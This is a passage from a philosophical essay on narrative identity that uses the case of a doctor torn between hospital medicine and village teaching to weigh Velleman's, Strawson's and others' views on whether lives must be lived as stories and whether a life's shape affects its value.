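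He cannot then explain why a step makes sense by pointing to the good reasons for it, because that would be circular. He starts instead from causes, so an action makes sense, to begin with, if the person's own motives would explain it well.

People do something similar when they stop dithering by announcing what they will do. Someone lingering in the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home", and saying it gets her to leave. Velleman also cites experiments in which researchers kept people from behaving shyly in unfamiliar company by leading them to blame their nerves on something other than shyness. The subjects acted on their account of what they were feeling as well as on the feeling. He admits that such evidence supports his theory of agency only indirectly.

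Velleman's version of the story includes Nadia's past and her present motives. If she tells her colleagues that she will teach this winter, and the two pulls are fairly evenly matched, her wish to make sense to herself may be enough to get her to the village. This is the clearest of the four accounts of how a story could lead to action. It also requires less unity than the others. Velleman thinks people tell many small stories about themselves, about answering the phone or scratching an itch, which never become parts of one life story, so Nadia could decide what to do this winter without unifying her life.

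But if either announcement would come true, Nadia can't tell that she chose well from the fact that hers did. Velleman discusses a troubling example from the psychologist Prescott Lecky. An intelligent student keeps misspelling words despite years of extra lessons, because he has come to think of himself as a poor speller. Lecky thought the same need to act consistently with his idea of himself makes the student misspell words and refuse to steal. Velleman thinks Lecky overstates this but would like it to be partly true. If it is, Nadia might stay on the ward year after year because she thinks of herself as the doctor who never leaves, much as the student keeps misspelling words.

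It is also unclear what making sense means. According to Ward's *Moving Stories* (2019), Velleman at first treated a coherent story as an appealing name for a consistent set of motives and plans, but later decided that people look for two kinds of intelligibility. One comes from causes and motives, and the other from the way a story arouses feelings and resolves them. The two can favor different choices. A doctoral student may finish a thesis she no longer values because abandoning it would leave those years without any resolution, even though weighing the likely gains and losses might lead her to stop. Ward does not dismiss the student's motive, and he thinks the sense people get from stories is the more basic kind. Still, Nadia has given fifteen years to the ward and only six summers to the school, so leaving medicine might well feel like breaking off in the middle of a plot. She could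 learn little from that feeling about which work she would value more from now on.

### Four ways to tell it

Each of these accounts leaves the narrator to work out how the commitments fit together. She can put them in sequence, as here:

> Nadia will stay on the ward until she is 50. Then she will go home and teach, and the children will have a teacher who has seen something of the world.

A timetable could put the same jobs in the same order, but the story also presents staying on the ward as preparation for the school. The defence of MacIntyre in the Claremont Review of Books supports this kind of plot by arguing that goods must take different forms at different stages of one life. Velleman has also argued that the order of good and bad times affects how well a life goes.

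Pursuing ideals one after another works well when they can wait. Someone who wants to raise children and sail round the world may lose little by doing one and then the other. Nadia's ideals fit this approach less well. If she leaves at 50, she will not have been a doctor who never left, and the children who are eight this winter will be seventeen. The plan also depends on her still agreeing with it at 50. Until then, it gives her a reason to stay where she is, and she may still miss the school every February.

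A narrator can also make one commitment serve the other:

> Nadia always belonged to the village. She went away to study medicine so that someone in the village would one day understand it, and every year on the ward has made her more useful at home.

Here she betrays nothing by working in the city, because she was there for the village's sake all along. Wordsworth tells his own life similarly in *The Prelude*, where Nature shapes him from infancy. *Wordsworth’s Prelude, Poetic Autobiography, and Narrative Constructions of the Self* argues that people need rich accounts of themselves to evaluate their past actions and guide their future ones, but that a built-in purpose like Wordsworth's makes the poem a poor model for understanding a real life. Nadia's case shows one reason. If she left at 18 thinking that the village had nothing more to teach her, she did not leave for its sake, and the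 plot gives her a purpose she never had.

She can also reverse the plot, so that she spends summers teaching at the school to rest for her work on the ward. To test this version, she can ask whether she would give up teaching if it no longer helped her medical work. If she came back exhausted every September and still went again in June, teaching was never just a rest, and calling it one would settle the conflict by misdescribing one side of it.

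Or she can look for a third description that covers both commitments:

> Nadia looks after people everyone else is too busy for. She does this at a bedside in winter and in a classroom in summer.

On this telling neither job is a betrayal, since she is doing the same thing in both places. This can be a real discovery, and it might lead her to options she had overlooked, such as training young doctors or holding a clinic at the school. One of these might satisfy her better than either of her present jobs. But a description broad enough to cover both commitments gives her no reason to prefer one, and a more precise description tends to favour one of them. If she describes her work as looking after people on the worst night of their lives, that favours the ward. And perhaps part of what she loves about teaching is that the children are well and do not need looking after.

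Nadia might not need the third description. Altshuler discusses a proposal by the philosophers Lumsden and Ulatowski, who think people live by several narrative threads and switch between them mostly without noticing. The stories a person tells on a first date and in a job interview can differ in themes, vocabulary and values. On this view, Nadia could be wholly a doctor in March and wholly a teacher in July. Altshuler replies that such threads can hardly exist without many links between them, because what someone wants in one part of life depends on her experience in the others. This seems true of Nadia, who probably learned some of her patience with frightened children in class from treating frightened patients. Even if no single story covers her whole life, each thread has to include parts of the other.

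That leaves the plot in which she gives one commitment up:

> Nadia was a good doctor for fifteen years. After her first summer at the school, she began counting the weeks until she could go back. She is a teacher now, and she can say exactly what she misses about medicine.

A story like this could unify Nadia's life in the way Walker thinks a religious convert's life is unified, with each phase making sense in light of the other. Suppose the convert used to mock believers and now prays every morning. He can explain why he mocked them and what began to trouble him about it, and a friend who knew him only as a mocker could follow the steps that led him to prayer. He doesn't have to approve of both phases, but his account must include the one he rejects as part of his own history.

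This is why Walker is not troubled when a convert says he is no longer the same person. By comparing himself with the man he was, the convert implicitly treats that man as part of his past. Someone who simply stopped thinking about his former life would be less unified, though his body and the people who know him would make a complete break unlikely. Converts' stories still need careful reading. Conversions often take years, though they are popularly imagined as sudden. McKinnon, who uses *Time and Narrative* to read conversion stories, warns that readers who ignore the shape of the story may confuse the story with the process it describes.

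Walker's account partly answers what Altshuler calls the Fragmentation Objection. According to this objection, any unified story has to leave out the parts of a person that don't fit, and these keep influencing her after she stops acknowledging them. If she includes everything, the story loses its unity. A convert can avoid some of this problem by including his rejected beliefs in the story as things he used to believe.

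The convert can speak of his old beliefs in the past tense because he no longer holds them. Something changed his mind before he told the story, and the story explains the change. Nadia still wants to be a doctor. If she moved to the village, said that she had left medicine behind, and then lay awake whenever an ambulance went past, she would have told the convert's story too early. Telling it for some years might help make it true, as Velleman's theory would predict. It might also turn her wish to be a doctor into the kind of excluded motive that Altshuler describes, one that still influences her but that she no longer acknowledges.

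Whichever of the four stories Nadia told, she would still feel drawn to both the ward and the school. She could even tell a story that doesn't join the commitments, about a woman who loved two kinds of work, went back and forth between them for thirty years, and was sorry every time she left. By Walker's standard that life is unified, since each departure makes sense in light of the return.

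## Strawson's case against living by stories

Nadia may not want a story at all. If a friend asked how the ward and the school fit together, she could answer that one is in the city and the other in the village, and feel she had left nothing out. Galen Strawson thinks many people live like this and that nothing is wrong with them. His *Against Narrativity* (2004) tries to refute two claims he thought had become fashionable in fields from philosophy and literary studies to psychotherapy and medicine.

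### Two theses and four positions

Strawson distinguishes two claims. The psychological Narrativity thesis is that people ordinarily experience their lives as a story, or at least as a collection of stories. The ethical Narrativity thesis is that a good or fully personal life requires experiencing it that way. A person can accept one, both or neither, because the first is about how people are and the second is about how they should live.

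Strawson thinks most academics accept both theses. They can still hold that people would benefit from seeing their lives as stories more than they already do, or that people often get their stories wrong. Others, including Plutarch, accept only the ethical thesis and think people who do not naturally live by stories should learn to. Jean-Paul Sartre accepted only the psychological thesis. The protagonist of his novel *Nausea* remarks that a man is always a teller of stories and tries to live his life as if he were recounting it. Sartre regretted this and thought it made people's lives inauthentic.

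Strawson rejects both theses, and his main counterexample is himself. To refute them, he needs only to show that a healthy person can live well without experiencing life as a story. Defenders of the psychological thesis are describing human nature, not just the habits of a majority, so even one such person counts against them. Because that person lives well, the example also counts against the ethical thesis.

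He also thinks the two theses are harmful. People who don't fit the theses may conclude that something is wrong with them, and a therapist who believes both may press patients to find stories they have no use for.

### Remembering a fall from a boat

A person can think of herself as a whole human being or as an inner mental presence, which Strawson calls a self. Henry James wrote that one of his early books seemed the work of another person, a rich relation who let him claim "a shy fourth cousinship". James did not doubt that he was the human being who had written the book, but he did not feel that he was the same self.

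Strawson calls people Diachronic if they naturally think of the self they now are as something that was there in their further past and will be there in their further future. Episodic people do not. Suppose Nadia left the village by bus. If she is Diachronic, she remembers the journey and feels that she herself was on the bus. If she is Episodic, she may remember it just as vividly and know that she took it, but not feel that the self now remembering was there.

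Strawson counts himself as Episodic. He once fell out of a boat, and he remembers the fall from the inside, with the water rushing up towards him. He knows it happened to the human being he is, but it does not seem to him to have happened to the self who is remembering it. He also claims that this self was in fact not there. As Mackenzie and Poltera explain, he holds that a human life contains a succession of selves, each lasting only for an unbroken stretch of consciousness, or about three seconds. This claim is much harder to believe than his report about the boat, but his case against the two theses does not depend on it.

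The two types are not absolute. An Episodic person may wince at an embarrassing memory as something that happened to her, and a Diachronic person may feel cut off from a year she remembers well. Strawson assumes that genes largely determine a person's type, that every culture contains the same spread of types, and that a person can become more or less Episodic depending on age, health or what she is doing. He offers no evidence for these assumptions. Going by their writings, he classes Montaigne, Virginia Woolf and Bob Dylan as Episodic, and Plato and St Augustine as Diachronic. He expects the two types to misjudge each other. Diachronics may find the Episodic life chilling and empty, and Episodics may find the Diachronic life clogged and self-absorbed.

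### Four separate tendencies

A Diachronic person feels that she was there in her past, but living by a story takes something more. Strawson distinguishes three further tendencies that people often confuse with being Diachronic. Form-finding is looking for unity or pattern in one's life, or in large parts of it. Story-telling is thinking of one's life as fitting some recognised kind of story, and his model for it is the good journalist or historian, who selects and connects the facts without distorting them. Revision is unconsciously falsifying one's own past.

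Nadia might feel that the self she is now left home at 18, which would make her Diachronic. She might notice that she always leaves places soon after people begin to depend on her, which is form-finding, or think of her life as a homecoming, which is story-telling. She might sincerely remember crying at the bus stop when in fact she was delighted to go, which is revision. Story-telling is a kind of form-finding, but Strawson sees no other necessary connection among the four. He thinks that Jack Kerouac was an Episodic who looked for larger form. One Diachronic person may feel no need for a pattern in a disjointed life, while another may look for one because the disorder distresses him.

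Strawson classifies other writers by the tendencies they build into living by a story, and then classifies himself.

| | Diachronic | Form-finding | Story-telling | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's account of people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sartre's account of people | Not his main concern | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schechtman's 1996 account of people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible, but not to a significant degree |
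| Strawson's account of himself | No | No | No | No |

Strawson admits that his claim not to revise his past is the most vulnerable of the four, because people who revise theirs do not notice they are doing it.

In Strawson's view, form-finding and story-telling are enough to make someone live by a story, even if she is not Diachronic. This weakens one of his own arguments. Early in the paper he supposes that only Diachronic people can live by stories, so Episodic people don't. By the end he has dropped that supposition. An Episodic person could then still turn her life into a story, so the existence of Episodic people does not refute the psychological thesis. Episodic people who also lack the story-telling tendency do count against it. Strawson says that he is one of them and that he has no sense of his life as a narrative of any sort.

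### Does making coffee count?

Some defenders of narrative count making coffee as narrative, because a person has to think ahead and do things in the right order. Strawson replies that the psychological thesis is then true but trivial. It is equally trivial if it means only that each life is the development of one human being who could be the subject of a good biography, because a horse could be too. The thesis is worth arguing about only if it means that a person sees or feels her own life as a story. Strawson thinks this is false, because some people don't.

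Hutto, in *Narrative and Understanding Persons*, questions whether the small cases are trivial. He notes that Strawson takes his standard of triviality from Taylor, who did not think people need a narrative to decide where to go in the next five minutes. Hutto suggests that short accounts of what one is doing may matter just as much to understanding oneself. If so, the difference between Strawson's types would presumably disappear. Velleman's many small stories would then be central to the subject, and Strawson would have them too.

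But this gives defenders of life stories little of what they wanted. Hutto himself cites the philosopher Cooper, who argued against MacIntyre that reasons for acting are "little narratives" from which nobody can infer a grand narrative of a whole life. A little narrative can explain why Nadia is packing a bag in June, but not how the doctor and the teacher belong together.

Another objection is that Strawson's idea of a story is too old-fashioned. Hyvärinen (2012), in *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, argues that Strawson takes a conventional tale with a developing plot as his model and assumes that every theorist of narrative identity does the same. Ricoeur, for one, was interested in modern novels whose heroes barely have an identity. Hyvärinen also finds it odd that Strawson's Episodics include Woolf and Stendhal, who wrote celebrated narratives, while his Diachronics include no prominent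 novelist.

The point about novelists is weak, since someone can write a novel without experiencing her own life as one. Strawson, for example, describes Iris Murdoch as both strongly Episodic and a natural storyteller. The point about the definition is stronger. If a story may consist of fragments without a developing plot, many more people live by stories than Strawson allows. But Hyvärinen also says that he could tell an interviewer about his life without experiencing it as a narrative, so his account gives the psychological thesis little support.

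The defender may still insist that Strawson has stories about himself that he is unaware of. Strawson replies that this is just not so, and calls the result a stand-off.

### What revision proves

Strawson makes limited use of revision, although it might look like his best argument because a story that falsifies a life is a poor guide to it. As he uses the term, a person who lies about her past is not revising it, although she may begin to if she comes to believe the lie. Nor is someone who changes her view of her past because she now sees it more clearly.

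Strawson thinks that almost everyone who lives by stories revises them to some extent, though not always to flatter themselves. John Dean testified at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon, and tapes later showed that he had been right about where each man stood but wrong about what they had said on particular occasions. Strawson sees no reason to blame pride for the mistakes. Other people revise to their own disadvantage, or forget the good things they have done.

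Strawson does not think that living by a story always involves falsifying one's past. Some people's memories are fundamentally accurate, and a person can connect the events of her life as an honest historian would. He therefore says outright that the ethical thesis survives the objection that it makes a good life depend on believing falsehoods. He rejects the thesis because he thinks that people can live well without stories.

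He nevertheless regards storytelling as a bad way to know oneself. People smooth and embellish their past when they retell it, and he cites neuroscience research as showing that every conscious recollection alters the memory. He concludes that the more people narrate themselves, the further they risk moving from the truth. The research supports a weaker conclusion. If every recollection alters a memory, then Strawson alters his when he thinks about the boat, whether or not he makes a story of it, and some alterations may be corrections. Storytelling is worse than plain remembering only if the wish for a good plot pushes the changes in one direction. This could easily happen to Nadia, because her homecoming story depends on her having been bored with the village at 18, so each time she tells it she has a motive to remember it that way.

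### An Episodic Nadia

Strawson does not advise people to ignore their past. He says his own has profoundly shaped him, but he cares about it only for its effects on how he is now. He compares moral development to music, where a pianist's years of practice are present in her playing even if she cannot recall a single session.

Strawson thinks self-understanding can be equally piecemeal. A patient in psychotherapy may learn that her current anxiety comes from the way two people treated her when she was very young. She can benefit from this without fitting it into a plot, or even connecting it with the next thing she learns. Ideally, he says, a person acquires "an assorted basketful of understandings, not a narrative".

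Strawson does not discuss Nadia's conflict, so this is a reconstruction of how an Episodic person could deal with it. An Episodic Nadia would know her record as a doctor and a teacher, but she would have no interest in which choice better continued it, or in what she had made of her life. She would ask what she cares about now. Her years on the ward would count because they have made her quick to see when a patient is getting worse, a skill she would hardly use at the school. She would give no weight to the thought that leaving would waste fifteen years. This Nadia would barely feel the temptation that Ward's doctoral student gives in to when she finishes a thesis she no longer values. The newspaper columnist Oliver Burkeman repeats a similar warning, that Diachronics may be lured into a choice that fits the "story so far" when a radical change would be better.

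Her basket of insights might include that she sleeps badly in the week before she returns to the ward but well once she is there, and that she finds the village most attractive just after her mother has phoned. She could use both insights without deciding how they are related.

Nadia's two ideals would change as well. The doctor who never leaves and the teacher who went home are both characters whose whole lives matter, and someone who does not feel that she was there at 18 has little reason to want to be either. She could still want to be a doctor whom patients can rely on and a teacher who knows her pupils well. The part of her conflict that would remain even if the hospital were next door to the school would largely disappear, though she would still have to decide where to work this winter.

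If she cared more about one of the two jobs, she could take it without having to justify it as part of a life story. If she cared about them equally, she would have nothing else to base her choice on. She might also care most about the school every June and most about the ward every September, and resign each time. Only her concern for the patients and the children could prevent that, so it matters whether an Episodic person can stay loyal to people over time.

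### Loyalty without a story

The philosopher Kathy Wilkes argued that nobody could be a responsible agent or a friend if her self lasted only three seconds. Strawson replied in "Episodic Ethics" (2007). According to Hutto, who edited the volume it appeared in, Strawson argues that the psychological mechanisms behind conscience and responsibility are much older than anyone's sense of lasting through time, and so cannot depend on it. He thinks that moral responsibility is fundamentally an instinctive responsiveness to things, and that praise and blame should concern the virtues and vices a person has now. He also says that guilt adds nothing to moral being.

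Strawson treats love and loyalty in the same way. They are present dispositions, however they came about, and a person can have them without continually recalling the past. Strawson's favourite example is Montaigne, who thought himself better at friendship than at anything else and had a terrible memory. When Montaigne forgot things, people accused him of ingratitude, and he complained that they were judging his affection by his memory.

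Mackenzie and Poltera answer that friendship and love make no sense without a history. This is true, but Strawson can accept it. Suppose a colleague once sat up all night with Nadia's sick mother. To be grateful, Nadia has to know that this happened and that it was her mother, but she does not have to feel that her present self was there. The same is true of keeping her promise to the children.

Integrity is a more difficult case. *Spectator to One's Own Life* (2024) argues that someone living the non-Diachronic life Strawson describes would probably be psychologically fragmented and would certainly lack the capacity for integrity. If integrity means refusing to do wrong, an Episodic person seems capable of it. A doctor can refuse a bribe because taking it would harm her patients, and it isn't obvious that she would be a better doctor if she also reflected that she had never taken one. But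 if integrity means standing by a commitment because it has long been one's own, an Episodic person seems to lack something. Nadia wants this kind of integrity when she wishes never to leave her post.

An Episodic person may also excuse herself too easily. Hyvärinen was a dogmatic Marxist-Leninist in the 1970s, and he now finds the young man he was almost unrecognisable. He thinks it would be "a rather cheap trick" to say that his present self was not there. He would rather ask how far he still thinks and acts as he did then. Strawson could welcome that question, because it is about the present effects of the past, but a person with no interest in her past is less likely to ask it.

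Strawson fears death, although by his own account the self he now is will not be there when it comes. Hutto reports Kathy Behrendt's objection that Strawson has no reason for this fear. Strawson appeals to the infinite non-existence that death threatens, but an infinite non-existence also preceded his birth, and that does not frighten him. He can say, as he does in the 2004 paper, that his concern for the future is visceral and needs no reason. Behrendt thinks that narrative theorists do no better, because they tend to regret only a death that interrupts a story before its proper end, and most people are not so calm about their own deaths.

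### Elyn Saks

Mackenzie and Poltera think that real Episodic experience is a disaster, and they use the memoir of Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia, to show what it is like. Saks writes that in a psychotic episode sights, sounds, thoughts and feelings do not go together, random moments follow one another, and every sound and memory demands the same attention. She cannot separate delusion from reality, and she loses touch with her past, her future and other people. Mackenzie and Poltera argue that a person needs some sense of connection with her past and future to have coherent experience at all, and needs to be able to integrate her experience into a self-narrative to live well. They defend using an illness as evidence by pointing out that psychologists routinely learn how healthy minds work from cases in which something has failed.

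They also complain that Strawson gives no test for telling healthy from unhealthy Episodic experience, and this is fair. In 2007 he conceded that being Episodic may be linked to depression or dissociation. He added, without arguing for it, that becoming more Diachronic might itself be a form of dissociation for an Episodic person.

Even so, Saks loses much more in psychosis than the feeling that her present self was there in the past. She also loses the ability to put events in order. Strawson can place his fall from the boat in order with the other events of his life, and he can plan his week. Mackenzie and Poltera accept that his Episodic person can remember, plan and refer to himself, and they conclude that such a person must have a basic sense of temporal order. No doubt that is right, but knowing the order of events is not the same as feeling that one's present self was there for all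 of them. Saks's memoir shows how terrible it is to lose the order of events, but Strawson never argued for giving that up.

Saks's recovery is better evidence for the ethical thesis. She writes that her first psychoanalyst's calm presence acted like glue that held her together. While studying at Oxford she was in and out of hospital, and she wondered whether she was a mental patient or a student. For years she wanted to be her authentic self and believed that medication undermined it. Once she accepted her illness, she could see the drugs as helping her to be the person she wanted to be.

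Strawson would say that the therapy worked by giving Saks an explanation, and that such explanations need not form a story. He compares finding the cause of an anxiety with learning as an adult that a scar came from falling out of a pram. Mackenzie and Poltera reply that an explanation helps a patient only if it means something to her, so therapists must also attend to how she understands herself and her relationships. They are right, and the scar is a poor comparison. But a single insight can mean a great deal, and Saks's acceptance of her illness could be the most important thing in her basket.

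The two sides are closer than they sound, because Mackenzie and Poltera require much less coherence than Schechtman did in 1996. They require that a person can make sense of her experience and has a sense of herself as an agent with a past and a future, but not that she sees her life as a story or that her self-narrative is a seamless unity. They borrow Genevieve Lloyd's comparison with modern novels told from several points of view, and Hilde Nelson's idea of the self as a tissue of stories, some of which may conflict deeply. Much of what they require is what Strawson calls form-finding, which he allows may be part of the self-understanding that a good life needs.

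They still differ over whether the fragments need joining. Mackenzie and Poltera think that people must integrate them to flourish, and that nobody can fully govern her own life unless she sees herself as shaped by her history and projects herself into the future. Saks could plan an academic career, but her decision to marry brought on another psychotic episode. Her case is a good argument for integration when someone is denying a part of herself that affects everything she does. Nadia isn't denying either the doctor or the teacher in herself, so joining them might not help her sleep any better.

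### Schechtman's and Ricoeur's defenders

Strawson remarked that on the strong form of Schechtman's 1996 view he was not really a person. She softened the view in her 2007 reply. As Hutto describes it, she took a middle position on what a life narrative is, what it takes to have one and what follows from lacking one. The narrative need not have a well-defined plot or represent a quest, and it is neither a conscious project nor a purely unconscious process. She also distinguished person-narratives from self-narratives, which let her count Strawson as a person because he accepts responsibility for his past, however little he identifies with it.

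This removes the insult but leaves her open to his coffee-making objection, since someone who accepts that she owes an old debt is not obviously telling a story. Schechtman's other reply is more relevant to Nadia. She doubts that selves are as separate as Strawson thinks, like pearls on a string. In her view they overlap, and it is not always obvious whether part of a person is gone or only dormant. If Nadia moved to the village and felt that the doctor was no longer her, she might discover otherwise when a child collapsed in class. Strawson could call this a disposition she had all along. Either way, how she feels about her past at a given moment may be a poor guide to who she is.

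Arca draws on Ricoeur to broaden this doubt about introspection. Strawson relies on how his experience seems to him, but Ricoeur denied that people can view themselves directly. He held that they can understand themselves only by interpretation, through the language, symbols and stories of their culture. Arca adds that many people look inward and report that they are Diachronic, so introspection cannot show that Episodic people are right about what a self is. This is a good objection to Strawson's claim that his present self was in fact not there in the past. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people experience their pasts differently, which the conflicting reports tend to confirm.

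Arca also concedes more than most defenders of narrative. He says Ricoeur would reject the psychological thesis too, because Ricoeur did not think that people naturally experience their lives as stories. They borrow storytelling tools to understand lives that would otherwise be obscure to them. A life story does not have to be self-absorbed either, since usually somebody else asks a person who she is, and she owes that person a truthful answer. Strawson had complained that stories leave things out, quoting the writer V. S. Pritchett's remark that people live beyond any tale they enact. Arca sees this as an advantage, because a person can then go back to her past and find more in it.

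Arca's reply about revision only partly answers Strawson. He notes that people often reinterpret their past without deceiving anyone, but Strawson had already excluded honest reinterpretation from his definition of revision. For revisions that do distort the past, Arca appeals to a duty to be truthful about it. That duty is of limited help when people don't notice that they are falsifying, so Nadia would do better to check her story with someone who was at the bus stop.

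### How much an exception proves

Lukić (2024), in *Can Narratoscepticism Be a Valid Alternative?*, objects that Strawson's evidence for Episodic people consists of himself and some dead writers. Lukić also cites James Battersby, who complained that Strawson mostly argues against narrative and says little in support of his alternative, and Paul John Eakin, who complained that Strawson assumes all Episodics resemble him. These complaints are reasonable. A novelist who writes that an early book seems to be by someone else may be joking or distancing himself from a bad book.

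Lukić also argues that a few exceptions would not matter. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a psychopath, and moral philosophers do not rewrite their theories to suit psychopaths, so theorists of the self need not rewrite theirs to suit Episodics. He concludes that Strawson at most limits the psychological thesis. But a claim about everyone is false if it holds only for most people, and Lukić quotes Strawson's *The Subject of Experience* (2017), whose key claim is that human beings differ. The comparison also assumes what is in dispute. Moral philosophers set psychopaths aside because psychopaths lack the understanding that morality requires, and nobody has shown that Episodics lack it.

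His most worrying suggestion is that being Episodic may be an injury. People who have been through a trauma may stop looking back because it hurts and stop looking forward because they expect nothing. He thinks others may live in the present because a consumer society encourages them to. Both probably happen. But even if every Diachronic person who becomes Episodic does so for one of these reasons, it would not follow that people who have always been Episodic are damaged. Lukić replies that such people could learn to live by stories, and would need to so that their neighbours can make sense of what they do. In the 2017 book Strawson agrees that people can cultivate the disposition. Still, Nadia can tell the head teacher why she is late without thinking of her life as a story. Strawson's account of himself cannot show whether Episodic people are common or whether they do well, which are questions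 for psychologists.

In his later essay *The unstoried life*, Strawson (2018) turns from stories to unity in general. He argues that ethically serious people need not seek unity, harmony and coherence in their lives, contrary to what Schechtman and the psychologist Dan McAdams have suggested. His evidence is again largely literary, with quotations from writers including Proust, Keats and Alice Munro. *Muddling Through* (2018), a conversation about that essay, raises the reply that someone might exist as an individual without a story but could not be a whole human being. Wholeness could mean being one living creature, for which nobody needs a story, or being at peace with oneself. Many thoughtful people are not whole in the second sense, and Strawson denies that a good life requires it. If he is right, Nadia could live well even if she remained torn between the ward and the school for the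 rest of her life, though she would still have to tell the hospital by spring whether she was staying.

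## How an ending changes what earlier events mean

Nadia's answer to the hospital in spring will also change what she can truthfully say about her past. Her fifteen years on the ward will have been the time before she found her real work if she goes home for good, or the first half of a career if she stays until she retires. Philosophers disagree about whether such differences make a life go better or worse for the person living it. Nadia wants to know whether they do, and whether an ending that hasn't happened yet can help her decide about this winter.

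### Two lives with the same total

In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) quotes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin that compares two lives. Each is divided into five twenty-year periods, scored by how well off the person was. One life scores 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the other has the same scores in reverse. Both add up to 250, so they are equally good if the value of a life is the sum of the value of its parts. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, its total would be higher, and anyone who goes by totals would have to call it the better life.

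Velleman doubts that the value of a life is the sum of the well-being in its moments. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), he describes a life that begins in deprivation and rises through setbacks to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins blissfully and slides into misery in old age. He thinks most people would judge the rising life better even if both contained the same total well-being. By "better" he means a better life to have, not a better story. If well-being simply added up, he argues, someone reading a biography would finish the chapters on a happy childhood thinking that its subject was already fifteen years ahead, but people don't read biographies that way. A defender of totals could answer that the subject did have fifteen good years, and that no later disaster can take them away.

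Velleman thinks an upward slope only partly explains why some lives seem better than others. He considers two politicians invented by the philosopher Michael Slote. One reaches high office late, after years of obscurity, and the other reaches it young and then loses it permanently. Slote thought that good things count for more when they come late. Velleman asks what a politician would choose if he knew only that he would have ten successful years, and could have them in his thirties or his fifties. He suspects the man would be indifferent until he learned that the later success would complete a long climb and the earlier one would come just before a fall.

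Velleman then compares lives that improve at the same rate but whose events are connected differently. A politician spends years in obscurity, then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires early. Both events might improve his life by the same amount, so an observer could score both lives 2, 4, 6 and 8. But winning the election makes his earlier struggles a good investment, whereas winning the lottery makes them superfluous. In another example, ten years of a troubled marriage lead either to divorce and a happy second marriage or to happiness in the first marriage. Velleman thinks the second life is better, because the bad years became the foundation of the later happiness instead of a dead loss.

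He sees the same thing in the belief that people should learn from their misfortunes. If only totals counted, a grieving man whose friend urged him to learn from his tragedy could sensibly reply that he would rather learn the same lesson from a book. The reply sounds wrong because a lesson from a book, unlike one from the tragedy, would not change the tragedy's place in his life.

Connie Rosati tries to define this connection in *Narrative and Personal Good* (National Humanities Center, 2010). On her reading of Velleman, two events stand in a narrative relation if the later one affects the meaning of the earlier one, by limiting how a person can truthfully evaluate it and which emotions are appropriate to it. Nadia can truthfully call the 2021 vacancy the best luck she ever had if she goes home for good, or a pleasant accident if she stays on the ward.

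Velleman insists that later events cannot change how well off someone was at the time, though they can change how much that time contributes to the value of the person's whole life. If a patient whom everyone expected to die walked out of the hospital in 2014, that was a good day for Nadia, whatever she does at 42, but what she does later can change how much the day adds to the value of her life. He concludes that people have two separate interests, one in being well off at each moment and one in having a good life, and that no formula can derive the second from the first. He allows that some turns in a life story may be so bad that no amount of pleasant time could make up for them.

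He thinks that almost any beginning could be the beginning of a good life, but that by middle age a person is "composing the climax to a particular story" and may have only a few good ways to continue it. This seems to apply directly to Nadia, who is 41. He is also inclined to prefer an ending that rewards a person's past efforts to one that abandons them. Nadia has made most of her efforts in medicine, so this looks like a reason to stay. But while ten years of a bad marriage are worth little unless something comes of them, Nadia's patients got better at the time, so her years on the ward would not be wasted if she left now.

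### The slope or the connections

Fred Feldman, who defends the view that a life is as good as the pleasure it contains, suspects that people who prefer a life that improves are not comparing equal totals of pleasure. According to *The Narrative Calculus* (Kauppinen, 2014), he thinks they may tacitly add the pleasure of watching one's life improve, or may be responding to something like beauty in the improving life, which is not the same as its being good for the person who lives it.

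Dorsey responds to the suggestion about added pleasure by comparing two lives. O. J. Simpson was a celebrated football player, actor and commentator before his murder trial ruined his reputation and a later conviction sent him to prison. Dorsey invents J. O. Nospmis, who grows up amid gang violence, goes to prison at 25, and later becomes a successful basketball coach and a trusted broadcaster. He asks readers to suppose that Simpson minds being in prison now but doesn't mind having once been better off. Even then, the fall seems to Dorsey to make Simpson's life worse. He also rejects the idea that the shape of a life matters only because people want their lives to improve, since Nospmis might want to be a good coach without ever wanting a life that gets better over time. Both replies rest on judgements about cases, and a reader who doesn't share those judgements has little reason to be persuaded.

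Dorsey, however, argues that the best explanation of why a life's shape matters is compatible with adding up the value of its moments, and also with the principle that the timing of a good moment makes no difference in itself. Kauppinen shows that one way to combine shape with adding is to drop the assumption that only what happens at a moment determines its value. Suppose Nadia's first hard year as a doctor scores 4 taken alone. If she later saved a child's life using what she learned that year, the year might score 6, and an observer could then add up the revised scores.

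Velleman finds a view of this sort odd, because people say that a happy adulthood made up for a miserable youth, but not that it made the youth any less miserable. He seems right about how people talk. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* raises the opposite worry by criticising an argument that the shape of a life can be good for someone without being good for her at any particular time. The dispute doesn't seem to affect what Nadia should do, because on either account a later event can make her early years count for more.

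Velleman gives some weight to both the slope and the connections, whereas Kauppinen thinks the slope on its own is worth nothing. He borrows an example from Dorsey about two people in an Experience Machine, an imaginary device that produces convincing illusions. One has the illusion of a rising life and the other of a falling life, and both illusions are equally pleasant overall. Neither person seems better off. Kauppinen concludes that rising lives usually look better because in real life improvement tends to come from something the person did.

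He proposes to measure this by multiplying three factors. An event counts for more if it does more to promote the person's present or later goals, if those goals are more worthwhile, and if she earned her success through her own abilities. An event that hinders a goal counts against the life. Kauppinen admits that his measure of how far an event promotes a goal is intuitive, not exact. By this standard, Nadia's years on the ward already count for a lot. They would count for more if she later used what they taught her, so she has a reason to prefer work that draws on her past, whether in the city or the village.

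John Martin Fischer, whom Kauppinen lists among the influential defenders of narrative value, connects it with free will. In his view, people who act freely help to write the stories of their lives, and free action is valuable in the way that an artist's self-expression is. If the hospital closed and Nadia went home for lack of anything better, she would be in the same classroom as if she had chosen to go, but her return would express much less of who she is. Fischer's view gives her a reason to make the choice herself, but it doesn't help her decide what to choose.

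None of these arguments requires anyone to tell a story. Kauppinen says that the relations between the events of people's lives are good for them whether or not anyone narrates those events, so even a person like Strawson can have a life rich in narrative value. He thinks that telling one's story does a person good only by making her happier. Rosati gives the telling more importance, because she says it supports people's sense of their own worth, gives them a sense of direction and moves them forward by their own will. If Kauppinen is right, Velleman's examples give little support to the view that people make themselves by narrating their lives, because someone whose troubled marriage turned out well would have the better life even if she never thought about how it did.

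### What people say about Jen

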